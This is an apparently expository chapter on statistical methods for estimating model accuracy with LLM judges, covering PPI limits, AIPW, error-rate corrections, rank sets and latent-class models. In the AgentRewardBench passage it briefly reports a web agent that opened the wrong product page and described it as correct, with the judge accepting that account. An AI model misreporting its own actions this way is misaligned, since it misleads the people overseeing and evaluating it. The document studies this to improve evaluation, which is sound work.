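Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge can save only a limited share of human labels when it is no more capable than the model it grades. They first proved that, for pass/fail grades, power-tuned PPI with the best weight has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator. They then proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true grades at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. Such a judge can therefore at most double the effective number of human labels, however many answers it grades.

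The proof is easiest to follow if we replace each verdict with π, the share of answers with that verdict that people pass. Human grades of those answers have a variance of π(1 − π), which is the variance the verdict leaves unexplained. If we guessed each human grade by passing the answer with probability π, we would be wrong with probability 2π(1 − π), so the unexplained variance is half the error rate of these guesses.

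Suppose the model has accuracy θ and the judge agrees with people at most that often. Dorner and colleagues show that the guesses then have at least the model's error rate, 1 − θ, so the unexplained variance is at least (1 − θ)/2. The total variance is θ(1 − θ), so the unexplained share is at least 1/(2θ), which is never less than one half.

This also gives a tighter ceiling of 1 − 1/(2θ) for a model with accuracy θ. If the model is 90% accurate and the judge agrees with people at most 90% of the time, the judge can save at most 44% of the human labels. It reaches that ceiling if it marks as wrong every incorrect answer and an equal number of correct ones. For a model with 60% accuracy and a judge that agrees at most 60% of the time, the ceiling is 17%.

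The ceiling rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the human labels can be worth at most 2/ε times their number. In the worked example, the judge is wrong on 18% of answers and the model on 40%, so ε is 0.45 and the ceiling is 4.4 times the number of labels, but the labels are actually worth only 1.6 times their number.

The theorem mainly assumes that judging is about as hard as answering. This holds when the judge has to work out the answer itself, but often fails when it has a reference solution. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges, which had verified solutions, were right 96.5% of the time. If they erred equally often on correct and incorrect answers, using them would save about 86% of the labels needed to evaluate a model with 60% accuracy, though someone would still have to write the solutions. The theorem also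 assumes that the evaluator chooses which answers to label uniformly at random and uses no information about a question except the judge's verdict.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain on several benchmarks. On MMLU, they used the judge's answers in place of the answer key, and the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged MT-Bench answers, with expert votes taken as the truth, the gain was always below two, though close to it for some models. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the gain stayed below two even when the strongest model they tested judged the weakest.

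The gain rose somewhat for every model when the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave a probability for each MMLU answer instead of a single choice. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. These models are from 2024, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so it applies equally to a current model judged by one of similar ability.

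The gain can be much smaller than a factor of two if the model and the judge make the same mistakes. For example, when each question has two possible answers and the model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others, the judge shares all of the model's mistakes and marks those answers correct. Dorner and colleagues show that such a judge can save at most a ninth of the human labels.

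A subject-specific correction might exceed the limit, because a judge that is weaker overall may still be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues checked this on MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the gain was below two in every subject. When those models judged GPT-4, the gain exceeded two in six subjects with one judge and in one subject with the other.

Another way around the limit is to add outside knowledge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) fits the accuracy and the judge's error rates together by maximum likelihood, with bounds on how bad the judge can be. These bounds supply information that would otherwise have to come from labels, but they can bias the estimate if they are wrong.

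### Noise in the human grades

The idea is older than LLM judges. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) combined human grades with automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. The paper used control variates, a standard way to reduce noise in simulations, and the resulting estimator is essentially power-tuned PPI. It also proved that no unbiased estimator has a smaller worst-case variance.

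Their formula includes a limit that the pass/fail formulas above leave out. If two people can grade the same output differently, each label contains noise that no judge can predict. Let γ be the variance of this noise divided by the variance of the outputs' true average grades, and let ρ now be the correlation between the metric and those averages. With unlimited automatic grades, the labels are worth

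(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

times their number. If γ is 1, even a perfect metric can only double their value.

Chaganty and colleagues collected about 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions. Most of their grading tasks had a γ between 0.6 and 1.2, and the automatic metrics correlated only weakly to moderately with the human judgments. The metrics cut the cost of human grading by just 7% to 13%. If the human grades had been noiseless, the same metrics would have made each label worth 1.4 to 1.7 labels used without a metric. A perfect metric would have raised that to between 2.4 and 7.3 labels, even with the actual noise in the human grades.

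Part of the noise came from the question people answered. When they edited a summary until it was good and the edits were counted, γ was 0.36, compared with 1.00 when they rated overall quality. But editing cost about $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15, and it measures something slightly different, so a less noisy label is not always a better choice.

### Labelling some answers more often than others

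A human label is most useful where the judge's verdict leaves the human grade uncertain. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a strategy of having people label only the answers on which the language model is least confident. The judge's mean error will probably be larger on those answers than on the rest, so the ordinary PPI correction would be wrong. Reweighting can't correct the estimate either, because the other answers have no chance of being labeled.

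The solution is to keep the choice random but give answers different, known chances of a label. The augmented inverse-probability-weighted (AIPW) estimator then corrects for the unequal chances:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [ g(vᵢ) + (Rᵢ/φᵢ)(yᵢ − g(vᵢ)) ].

The sum covers all N answers. Here vᵢ is everything the evaluator knows about answer i before labelling, such as the judge's verdict and the answer's length. The imputation model g predicts the human grade from vᵢ, φᵢ is the probability that a human labels answer i, and Rᵢ is 1 if the answer is labelled and 0 otherwise.

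Suppose the imputation model predicts 0.8 for an answer that a person would grade 0, and the answer has a 10% chance of being labeled. Without a label, it contributes 0.8 to the estimate. With a label, it contributes 0.8 + 10 × (0 − 0.8), or −7.2. The average contribution is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 7.2, which is zero, the correct grade. It would be zero for any other prediction too, because dividing the correction by the chance of a label cancels out that chance in the average. A bad imputation model therefore widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the prediction for an answer doesn't use that answer's label. Evaluators ensure this by splitting the answers into groups and predicting each group from the labels in the others.

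Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that AIPW reduces to PPI with a weight of n/(n + m) when every answer has the same chance of a human label and the judge's own grade serves as the prediction. In the worked example, that weight is 0.83 and the interval is plus or minus 6.0 points.

The evaluator chooses each item's chance of being labelled, φᵢ, to minimise the variance of the estimate for a fixed number of labels. The variance due to labelling is proportional to the average of σᵢ²/φᵢ, where σᵢ² is the variance of the human grade given what the evaluator knows. This average is smallest when φᵢ is proportional to σᵢ. For pass/fail grades, σᵢ is √(g(1 − g)), where g is the predicted chance of a pass, so items with g closest to 50% should have the highest chance of being labelled.

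In the worked example, the verdicts alone offer no gain because predicted chances of 82% and 18% are equally uncertain. The evaluator needs something that separates the judge's reliable verdicts from its doubtful ones. Suppose half of the 1,200 answers are short and half are long, and the judge is wrong on 3% of the short answers and 33% of the long ones, which keeps the overall error rate at 18%.

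| Use of the 200 labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Power-tuned PPI, ignoring length | ±5.6 points |
| Predictions that use length, equal chances of a label | ±5.3 points |
| Predictions that use length, 147 labels on long answers and 53 on short ones | ±4.8 points |

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) applies the same idea to PPI. The method divides the outputs into groups, or strata, corrects the judge separately in each, and combines the results. Its intervals were considerably narrower than those from human labels alone or from ordinary PPI. It is most useful when the accuracy of the judge or the model varies between groups.

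The evaluator rarely knows in advance where the judge is unreliable. One strategy in *Large Language Model Hacking* trains a small model to predict the language model's errors from its grades and stated confidence. It then samples answers for human labeling in proportion to their predicted error, with 10% of the sampling uniform for stability. The uniform part also gives every answer some chance of being labeled, which AIPW requires. Without a minimum chance, a labeled answer with low predicted error could receive a very large weight.

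*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) tested a version that collects human labels in two waves. The first wave is random and is used to estimate where human grades are hardest to predict, and the second concentrates on those cases. On a partly simulated benchmark of four AI agents, AIPW had a bias below 0.3 points with both uniform and concentrated labels, and its 95% intervals contained the true value an average of 94% and 95% of the time, respectively.

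The gain from concentrating the labels was small. Ameur and colleagues compared the variance with that of an ideal plan that knows every σᵢ in advance:

| Task runs to be graded | Variance relative to the ideal plan |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.076 |
| 100,000 | 1.038 |
| 500,000 | 1.018 |
| Uniform labelling | 1.077 |

With 20,000 runs, two-wave labelling was no better than uniform labelling. Even the ideal plan would have narrowed the interval by less than 4%, because uncertainty about the human grade varied too little between runs. An evaluator with a few hundred labels should therefore usually choose which answers to label uniformly at random, unless earlier data show large differences in the judge's reliability.

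An ordinary 95% interval is valid at one sample size fixed in advance. If evaluators keep labelling until the interval looks narrow enough or excludes some value, each extra look adds another chance that it misses the true value. Ameur and colleagues recomputed the interval after every run in 200 simulated sequences of 3,000 runs, and it contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the sequences. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals built to be valid at all sample sizes at once, did so in 99.5%. It was wider on average at the end, so it is worth using only if the evaluator intends to look early.

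## Comparing models when the judge errs differently on each

The corrections in the last two sections relied on human labels for answers from the model being scored, so comparing ten models requires ten sets of labels. An evaluator can do less labeling by measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity on one model's answers and using those two numbers to correct every model's pass rate. This shared correction works if the judge has the same error rates on every model. Where researchers have checked, the rates often differ, and the correction can then rank the wrong model first and put a narrow interval around an incorrect estimate.

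### What has to stay the same

Suppose the 200 labelled answers in the worked example come from an old model with 60% accuracy, and the evaluator wants to score a new model whose true accuracy is 80%. The judge still passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so it passes 78% of the new model's answers. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives (0.78 − 0.30)/0.60, or 80%, which is right. Ordinary PPI subtracts the 6-point mean error measured on the old model and gives 72%. This is too low because the judge's mean error changes with the accuracy of the model it grades, and on the new model it is −2 points.

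Both estimates add a weighted difference in pass rates to the old model's human average, so one formula covers them. With a weight of λ on the judge, the bias from using old labels is

bias = (θ_old − θ_new)(1 − λJ).

The bias is zero for every pair of accuracies only if λ is 1/J, which is Rogan–Gladen's weight. Fiedler also shows algebraically that PPI with a shared calibration set becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator once its weight is chosen to remove the bias. Removing the bias when the labels come from another model therefore requires the large weight that made Rogan–Gladen the least precise method in the previous section.

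Lee and colleagues compared five estimators for this judge in the simulation described earlier, where the test accuracy was 50%. The table shows what must stay the same for each estimator to work, and the large-sample bias its formula implies at the simulation's lowest and highest calibration accuracies.

| Estimator | What must match between the two sets | Bias, calibration accuracy 25% | Bias, calibration accuracy 75% |
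|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | Nothing, but the judge's mistakes must cancel | +10 points | +10 points |
| Human labels only | Accuracy | −25 points | +25 points |
| Ordinary PPI | The judge's mean error | −10 points | +10 points |
| Average human grade for each verdict | Share of passed and of failed answers that are correct | −18 points | +16 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 0 | 0 |

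The simulation held the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed, so it can't show whether real judges keep the same error rates from one model to the next. Lee and colleagues note that these rates may differ between models if answer length, style or the type of prompt affects the judge.

### When the error rates change

Let q₁ and q₀ be the sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set, J their Youden's J, and q₁′ and q₀′ the rates on the new model's answers. The new model's pass rate is θq₁′ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀′). Putting this into the Rogan–Gladen formula and subtracting θ gives the bias that Ameur and colleagues derive:

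bias = [ θ(q₁′ − q₁) + (1 − θ)(q₀ − q₀′) ] / J.

Suppose a model with 60% accuracy writes more persuasive wrong answers, so the judge's specificity is 0.6 instead of 0.7. The judge passes 70% of the answers, and the shared correction turns this into 66.7%, which is 6.7 points too high. An equal fall in sensitivity would make the score 10 points too low. This error is larger because the model has more correct answers than incorrect ones. More data would not reduce either error.

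Two models are ranked in the wrong order when the difference between the biases in their scores is larger than the true gap and favours the weaker model. Suppose model A has 65% accuracy and the judge grades it with its usual error rates, while model B, the persuasive one, has 60% accuracy. The judge passes 69% of A's answers and 70% of B's. After the shared correction, A scores 65% and B scores 66.7%.

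A shared correction could never have put these two in the right order. Subtracting one corrected score from the other cancels the specificity in the numerator and leaves

corrected difference = (difference in pass rates) / J.

For any judge better than guessing, J is positive, so the correction widens the gaps between the models' scores but ranks the models in the same order as the raw pass rates.

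The width of the interval doesn't reveal the problem either. When two pass rates are close, error in the estimated J hardly affects their difference, so the calibration set adds almost nothing to the width. The table compares ways of estimating A's lead over B when the true lead is 5 points. It assumes that both models answer the same 1,000 questions and that the paired difference between the judge's verdicts has a variance of 0.2.

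| Method | Human labels | Average estimate of A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | None | −1.0 points | ±2.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | 200 on A | −1.7 points | ±4.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | 200 on each | +5 points | ±15 points |
| Power-tuned PPI, separate | 100 on each | +5 points | ±11 points |
| Power-tuned PPI, separate | 200 on each | +5 points | ±8 points |

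The interval from the shared correction would contain the true lead only about 19% of the time. Separate PPI estimates for each model, using the same 200 labels in total, are unbiased, but the interval for the lead is too wide to show which model is better. Labelling both models' answers to the same questions would narrow that interval somewhat if the models tend to get the same questions wrong.

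### How much error rates differ between models

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured sensitivity and specificity for every pairing of 15 models as judge and answerer. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and the judges saw no reference answers. Sensitivity was mostly above 0.7 and rose slightly as the answering model got stronger, while specificity fell steeply. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. To make the comparison fair, they measured specificity only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

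This is likely because weak models make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface errors in the solutions, and it found fewer in those from stronger models.

A drop that large makes a shared correction useless. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.9 on both models, a correction measured on the weaker model would give the stronger one a corrected score of 98% when its true accuracy is 80%. This error exaggerates the lead of strong models over weak ones. Rankings are more likely to reverse between models of similar ability whose wrong answers differ in style.

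A judge's error rates depend on the questions as well as on the model being judged. Zhou and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as problems got harder, partly because the judges worked out their own solutions and compared them with the answer. In 39% of the cases where a judge rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. Error rates measured on easy questions may therefore not apply to a harder test, even for the same model.

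For AI agents, human labels show a reversal on real data. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 trajectories, the records of what an agent did on a task, from four web agents. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of working websites, the success rates were:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | +9.0 points |
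| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | +7.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | +5.2 points |

The judge ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, and applying the same correction to both scores would have kept that order. The percentages are consistent with about 78 tasks per agent, so the judge put Qwen2.5-VL two tasks ahead, while the experts put it seven behind. Lù and colleagues found that the judge often accepted an agent's own account of what it had done. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL opened the wrong product page and described it as the right one, and the judge accepted that description.

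A judge that treats all agents alike can also have different error rates for each, if the agents produce different kinds of trajectory. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of the *AgentRewardBench* data. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among the longest, a group that includes runs cut off at the step limit. Correcting each agent's score with error rates measured on the other three agents gave biases from +9.7 to −18.6 points. The analysis does not show that length itself causes these errors, since long trajectories may also come from harder tasks.

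Suppose a judge's sensitivity is 0.88 on short trajectories and 0.36 on long ones. Its average sensitivity is then 0.78 for an agent whose successes are 80% short trajectories, and 0.57 for an agent whose successes are 40% short. If the judge's specificity is 0.8 for both agents and the second agent's true success rate is 60%, correcting the second agent's score with the error rates measured on the first would give an estimate about 22 percentage points too low.

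Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict may make this worse. If the verdicts on a trajectory are independent, a majority of three raises the 0.88 to 0.96 but lowers the 0.36 to 0.30, which widens the gap between short and long trajectories.

### Two models and one correction

Fiedler studied shared corrections in simulations and then on real answers. In the simulations, one model's true accuracy was 5 points higher than the other's, and the judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity. One set of runs fixed the difference in J between the two models at 0.05 and lowered the judge's overall quality. The shared correction's coverage was too low even at moderate values of J, and fell further as J fell. The other set fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. When the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than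 the raw scores. PPI with separate labels for each model stayed close to 95% coverage as the judge's quality fell, and was comparatively stable as the difference in J grew.

The real answers came from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, where an answer key supplies the truth. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and measured the shared correction on Qwen's answers only. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points were:

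| | Biology | Mathematics | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma's answers | 0.094 | 0.397 | 0.342 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.382 | 0.516 | 0.446 |
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | +9.3 (5.6 to 12.8) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | +20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) |
| PPI, separate, same total labels | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to 13.3) |

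In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The raw scores already favored the wrong model, and dividing their difference by Qwen's J of 0.382 nearly tripled it. Giving each model its own Rogan–Gladen correction removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points because J was so low on Gemma's answers.

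PPI's estimate had the right sign in biology, but its interval also missed the true lead. This may be due to an unlucky split of the data rather than a fault in the method. PPI gives the judge little weight when J is low, so the estimate depends mostly on the labelled questions. Fiedler used only one split, and Gemma's lead was probably larger by chance on the calibration questions than on the test questions. The result was similar with a different judge, Gemma 4 31B, but that run is not independent evidence because it used the same split.

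Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between the models, with its interval, as well as J, before using the same correction for both. In biology, the interval ran from −0.46 to −0.13, which would have been a clear warning. In mathematics, it included zero, but the shared correction still gave a confident lead to the wrong model. An interval that includes zero is weak evidence that two models have the same J. In the example with the persuasive model B, an evaluator with 200 labels on each model would detect the difference in J only about one time in five.

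Even equal values of J would not justify using the same correction for two models. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one model, and the reverse on another, has a J of 0.6 on both. If the second model's true accuracy were 60%, correcting its score with the first model's error rates would give a result 33 points too low. Engineering showed a milder mismatch. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but specificity was 0.64 on Gemma's answers and 0.80 on Qwen's, a statistically clear difference. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

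### Checking a correction with a few labels

An evaluator can also test the correction on the new model. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) learn to predict reference grades from judge scores on one model's answers. They then collect a few reference grades for each other model and test whether the difference between the reference and predicted grades averages zero. This average difference is the error that would bias the model's average score, so the test doesn't require every error rate to stay the same.

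The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The translation passed the test when applied to a near-copy of the original model, a "premium" model and a model with a different prompt. It failed for a model made deliberately unhelpful, whose predicted grades were 0.31 too high. Because the reference grades came from GPT-5, the experiment shows that the test can detect a change relative to another language model's grades, but not that it can detect one relative to people's grades.

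The judge's error on an unhelpful model is easy to detect. With pass/fail labels and a judge like the one in the worked example, the differences between labels and predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.38. About a dozen labels would then give an 80% chance of detecting a 31-point error, but detecting a 5-point error with the same probability would take about 460. Passing a small check therefore rules out only large errors. An evaluator who has hundreds of labels for the new model can use them to correct its score directly with PPI and no longer needs the old correction.

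Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction learned on one task would work on another, using 13 judges that reported the probability that an answer was correct. The gap in the answering model's accuracy between two tasks was a poor predictor of the correction's failure. The correlation was only 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab also proved that unlabelled data from the new task can't guarantee a good correction without further assumptions, because two tasks can look identical until someone labels them.

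A few labels from the new task were more useful than many from the old one. A one-parameter adjustment fitted to 16 new labels did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a two-parameter correction carried over from the old task. Twelve of the judges were small open models, and automatic rules supplied the labels. The 16 labels were used to adjust the judge's stated probabilities, which is much easier than estimating a model's accuracy to within a few points.

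### Correcting each kind of answer separately

If error rates vary because models produce different kinds of answer, the evaluator can measure them for each kind. Lee and colleagues suggest separate corrections for, say, short and long answers. The evaluator applies Rogan–Gladen within each group and averages the results according to the new model's own mix of groups. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* pursues a related idea for the judge itself:

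 the method in this 2026 paper recalibrates a judge on many groups of answers at once, including groups defined by model family. It reduced the judge's group biases on pairwise benchmarks and also made its predictions more accurate.

Correcting each group separately requires labelled successes and failures in every group, and the number of groups grows quickly. Ameur and colleagues simulated trajectories sorted into 48 groups by length, task family and number of tool calls. With 600 labels, groups with at least five successes and five failures contained only 21% of the new agent's trajectories, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, they contained 80%, and the average error was still 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's own trajectories and using the AIPW estimator from the previous section gave an error of about 2 points.

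If a group has no labels, the data support only a range for the success rate. In one example, 20% of an agent's trajectories were of a type on which the judge's accuracy had never been measured. Those trajectories could all be failures or all be successes, so the agent's overall success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Assuming that the judge erred on these trajectories as it did on short ones gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below this range.

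On the partly simulated four-agent benchmark from the previous section, Ameur and colleagues also compared AIPW with corrections based on error rates, over 250 repetitions:

| Method | Average error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| One shared correction | 16.8 points | 1.6% |
| Error rates known for every kind of trajectory | 1.8 points | 93.9% |
| AIPW, uniform random labels | 2.3 points | 93.9% |
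| AIPW, more labels where grades are uncertain | 2.1 points | 95.0% |

The shared correction used exact error rates for the calibration trajectories, so more calibration labels could not have improved it. It never put all four agents in the right order, and its largest bias was 24.5 points. The size of these errors depends on how different the simulated agents are, so their size may not be typical of real leaderboards. AIPW's good coverage is more general because it follows from choosing the labelled trajectories at random.

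### Sets of possible ranks

A leaderboard compares every pair of models, and each comparison adds a chance of finding a difference where none exists. Eight models make 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good and the 28 tests were independent, testing each at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference 76% of the time.

Holm's method keeps that chance at 5% or below. For each pair, the evaluator calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equal. The evaluator then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/28, the next below 0.05/27, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that is too large and treats that pair and all the remaining ones as unresolved.

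Ameur and colleagues turn the resolved pairs into a set of possible ranks for each model. With K models, a model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models shown to be better than it, and its worst possible rank is K minus the number shown to be worse. Suppose five models have the scores below and only gaps of at least 6 points survive the correction:

| Model | Score | Shown to be better | Shown to be worse | Possible ranks |
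|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | None | C, D, E | 1–2 |
| B | 66% | None | D, E | 1–3 |
| C | 62% | A | E | 2–4 |
| D | 60% | A, B | E | 3–4 |
| E | 52% | A, B, C, D | None | 5 |

All the true ranks lie in these sets at least 95% of the time if the scores are unbiased. Holm's method controls only chance errors. If the judge favours model B, more questions will make B's false lead more convincing, so the scores should first be corrected using labels for each model's answers.

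When an evaluator can give only a range for each model's score, one model ranks above another only if its whole range is higher. Ameur and colleagues simulated 1,000 leaderboards in which the midpoints of the ranges were alternately 2.5 points too high and too low. The set of possible ranks that the full ranges gave each model always included its true rank, while ranking the models by midpoint never produced a fully correct order.

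### Tasks from the same repository

Programming tests often draw many tasks from a few code repositories, so the tasks are grouped questions. In a comparison, this grouping matters to the extent that repositories favour some models over others, because difficulty shared by all the models cancels in the paired differences.

Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 repositories with ten tasks each. When they treated the 400 tasks as independent, 18.8% of leaderboards showed at least one false difference, and the rank sets contained all the true ranks in only 81.3%. When they treated each repository as one unit and applied Holm's method to the statistical tests, these figures changed to 3.5% and 96.5%. Real benchmarks may have far fewer repositories, such as the 12 in SWE-bench Verified.

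### Leaderboards that update as results arrive

An evaluator who watches results come in may stop as soon as one model appears to be ahead. Ordinary intervals are then unreliable, but the confidence sequences from the previous section remain valid.

A confidence sequence works like a series of bets against each possible accuracy. To test a value such as 60%, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each new result at odds that would be fair if the accuracy were 60%. If the odds are fair, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the evaluator rules out 60% if that happens. The interval at any point contains the values not yet ruled out. Because the 5% limit holds however long the betting continues, the evaluator can check the interval after every result and stop at any time.

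The bets use the AIPW contributions, so they account for the judge's errors and for unlabelled answers. With ten models, the evaluator raises the threshold from 20 units to 200, so the chance that any of the ten sequences ever misses its true value is at most 5%.

The guarantee applies to an unchanging model on independently drawn tasks. It does not cover an agent that its developer updates during the evaluation, tasks grouped by repository, or tasks drawn without replacement from a small benchmark. In those cases the evaluator can fix the number of tasks in advance and start a new evaluation whenever the agent changes.

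## When human labels are missing or disputed

The corrections in the last three sections compared the judge's grades with human labels. An evaluator without labels can have several judges grade the same answers and infer their error rates from how often they agree, but only if the judges make their mistakes independently, which LLM judges usually don't. When people do label the answers, they may disagree about which ones deserve a pass, and the target quantity then depends on how the evaluator combines their grades.

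### Accuracy from agreement alone

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates when the true labels are unknown. In their latent-class model, each answer belongs to one of two unobserved classes, here correct and incorrect. The model assumes conditional independence, meaning that one judge's verdict is unrelated to another's among correct answers, and likewise among incorrect ones. Under this assumption, two judges agree more often than chance only because both tend to pass correct answers and fail incorrect ones.

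Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why this takes at least three judges. With R judges there are 2R + 1 unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each judge, and the accuracy. The frequencies of the possible verdict patterns give 2ᴿ − 1 independent numbers from which to estimate them. With two judges there are five unknowns but only three such numbers, and adding a third judge brings both counts to seven.

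Ameur and colleagues write the solution for three judges in terms of moments. The covariance c₁₂ is the average product of two judges' distances from their own pass rates, and the third central moment T is the average product of all three judges' distances. With θ for the accuracy and v for θ(1 − θ),

c₁₂ = vJ₁J₂, and likewise for the other two pairs,

T = v(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃.

Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels every J and leaves 1/v − 4, which gives the accuracy.

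Suppose three judges like the one in the worked example grade a very large number of answers. Each has a J of 0.6 and the accuracy is 60%, so each covariance is 0.24 × 0.36, or 0.0864, and T is 0.24 × (−0.2) × 0.216, or about −0.0104. An evaluator who sees only these moments calculates a ratio of 0.167, so v is 1/4.167, or 0.24, and θ is either 40% or 60%. Because T is negative, θ is 60% if the judges are better than guessing. J² is then 0.0864/0.24, or 0.36, so J is 0.6. The evaluator can use J and the pass rate of 66% to recover the sensitivity of 0.9 and the specificity of 0.7.

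With 1,000 answers, the delta method gives an interval of plus or minus 6.5 points, the same as ordinary PPI with 200 human labels. With 10,000 answers, it would be about plus or minus 2 points. The method is tempting because it needs no human labelers and the interval keeps shrinking as answers are added.

Two judges are enough to estimate accuracy without human labels if they grade two groups of answers that differ in accuracy. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed this for medical tests on two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's assumptions, including that each test has the same error rates in both populations. An evaluator could use two models' answers as the two populations, but judges often have different error rates on different models. If the models' true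 accuracies were 60% and 80%, and both judges' specificity fell from 0.7 on the first model to 0.6 on the second, the method would give accuracies of about 65% and 88%.

### When judges share mistakes

Now suppose the three judges' shared errors add 0.03 to each covariance and leave T unchanged. The same equations give an accuracy of about 56.5% instead of 60%. They also make the judges look better than they are, with a J of 0.69, because they assume that all agreement comes from the judges responding to the truth.

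Shared errors can also push the estimate up. Suppose 40 of every 400 incorrect answers are so persuasive that all three judges pass them, and the judges err independently on the rest, with the same overall error rates as before. The equations now give 63.7%. In effect, the model counts the 40 persuasive answers as correct, which would make 640 correct answers in 1,000.

Three judges' verdicts can't reveal either problem, because seven unknowns can fit seven numbers exactly. In Walter and Irwig's own example, three radiologists looked for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it and that the second reader made more errors than the other two. But Walter and Irwig note that the results are also consistent with shared errors between the first and third readers. A fourth judge leaves six spare numbers for testing the fit.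 However, the analyst has to know which judges depend on each other to repair a bad fit, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out for medical tests.

Researchers usually measure dependence as the correlation between two judges' errors. In the worked example, this correlation would be 0.07 for conditionally independent judges, because all of them err more often on incorrect answers. It is 0.27 with the extra 0.03 of covariance and 0.21 with the persuasive answers.

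Real judges have error correlations in this range or above it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges (five models with two prompts each) that chose the better of two answers. For GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91% to 93% of the time, the correlation was 0.56. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families. Those judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were checked against the majority view of 100 people.

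Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, but also between models that were individually accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' data, strong judges from different providers were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other. The correlation between strong and open-weight judges was only 0.07. But a latent-class model needs three dissimilar judges, and any three drawn from these two groups include at least two from the same group.

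Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method. On the main data set, a majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been about 94% accurate, but the real panel was 72% accurate. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges on any data set. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such item. No weighting of the votes can correct an item that every judge gets wrong.

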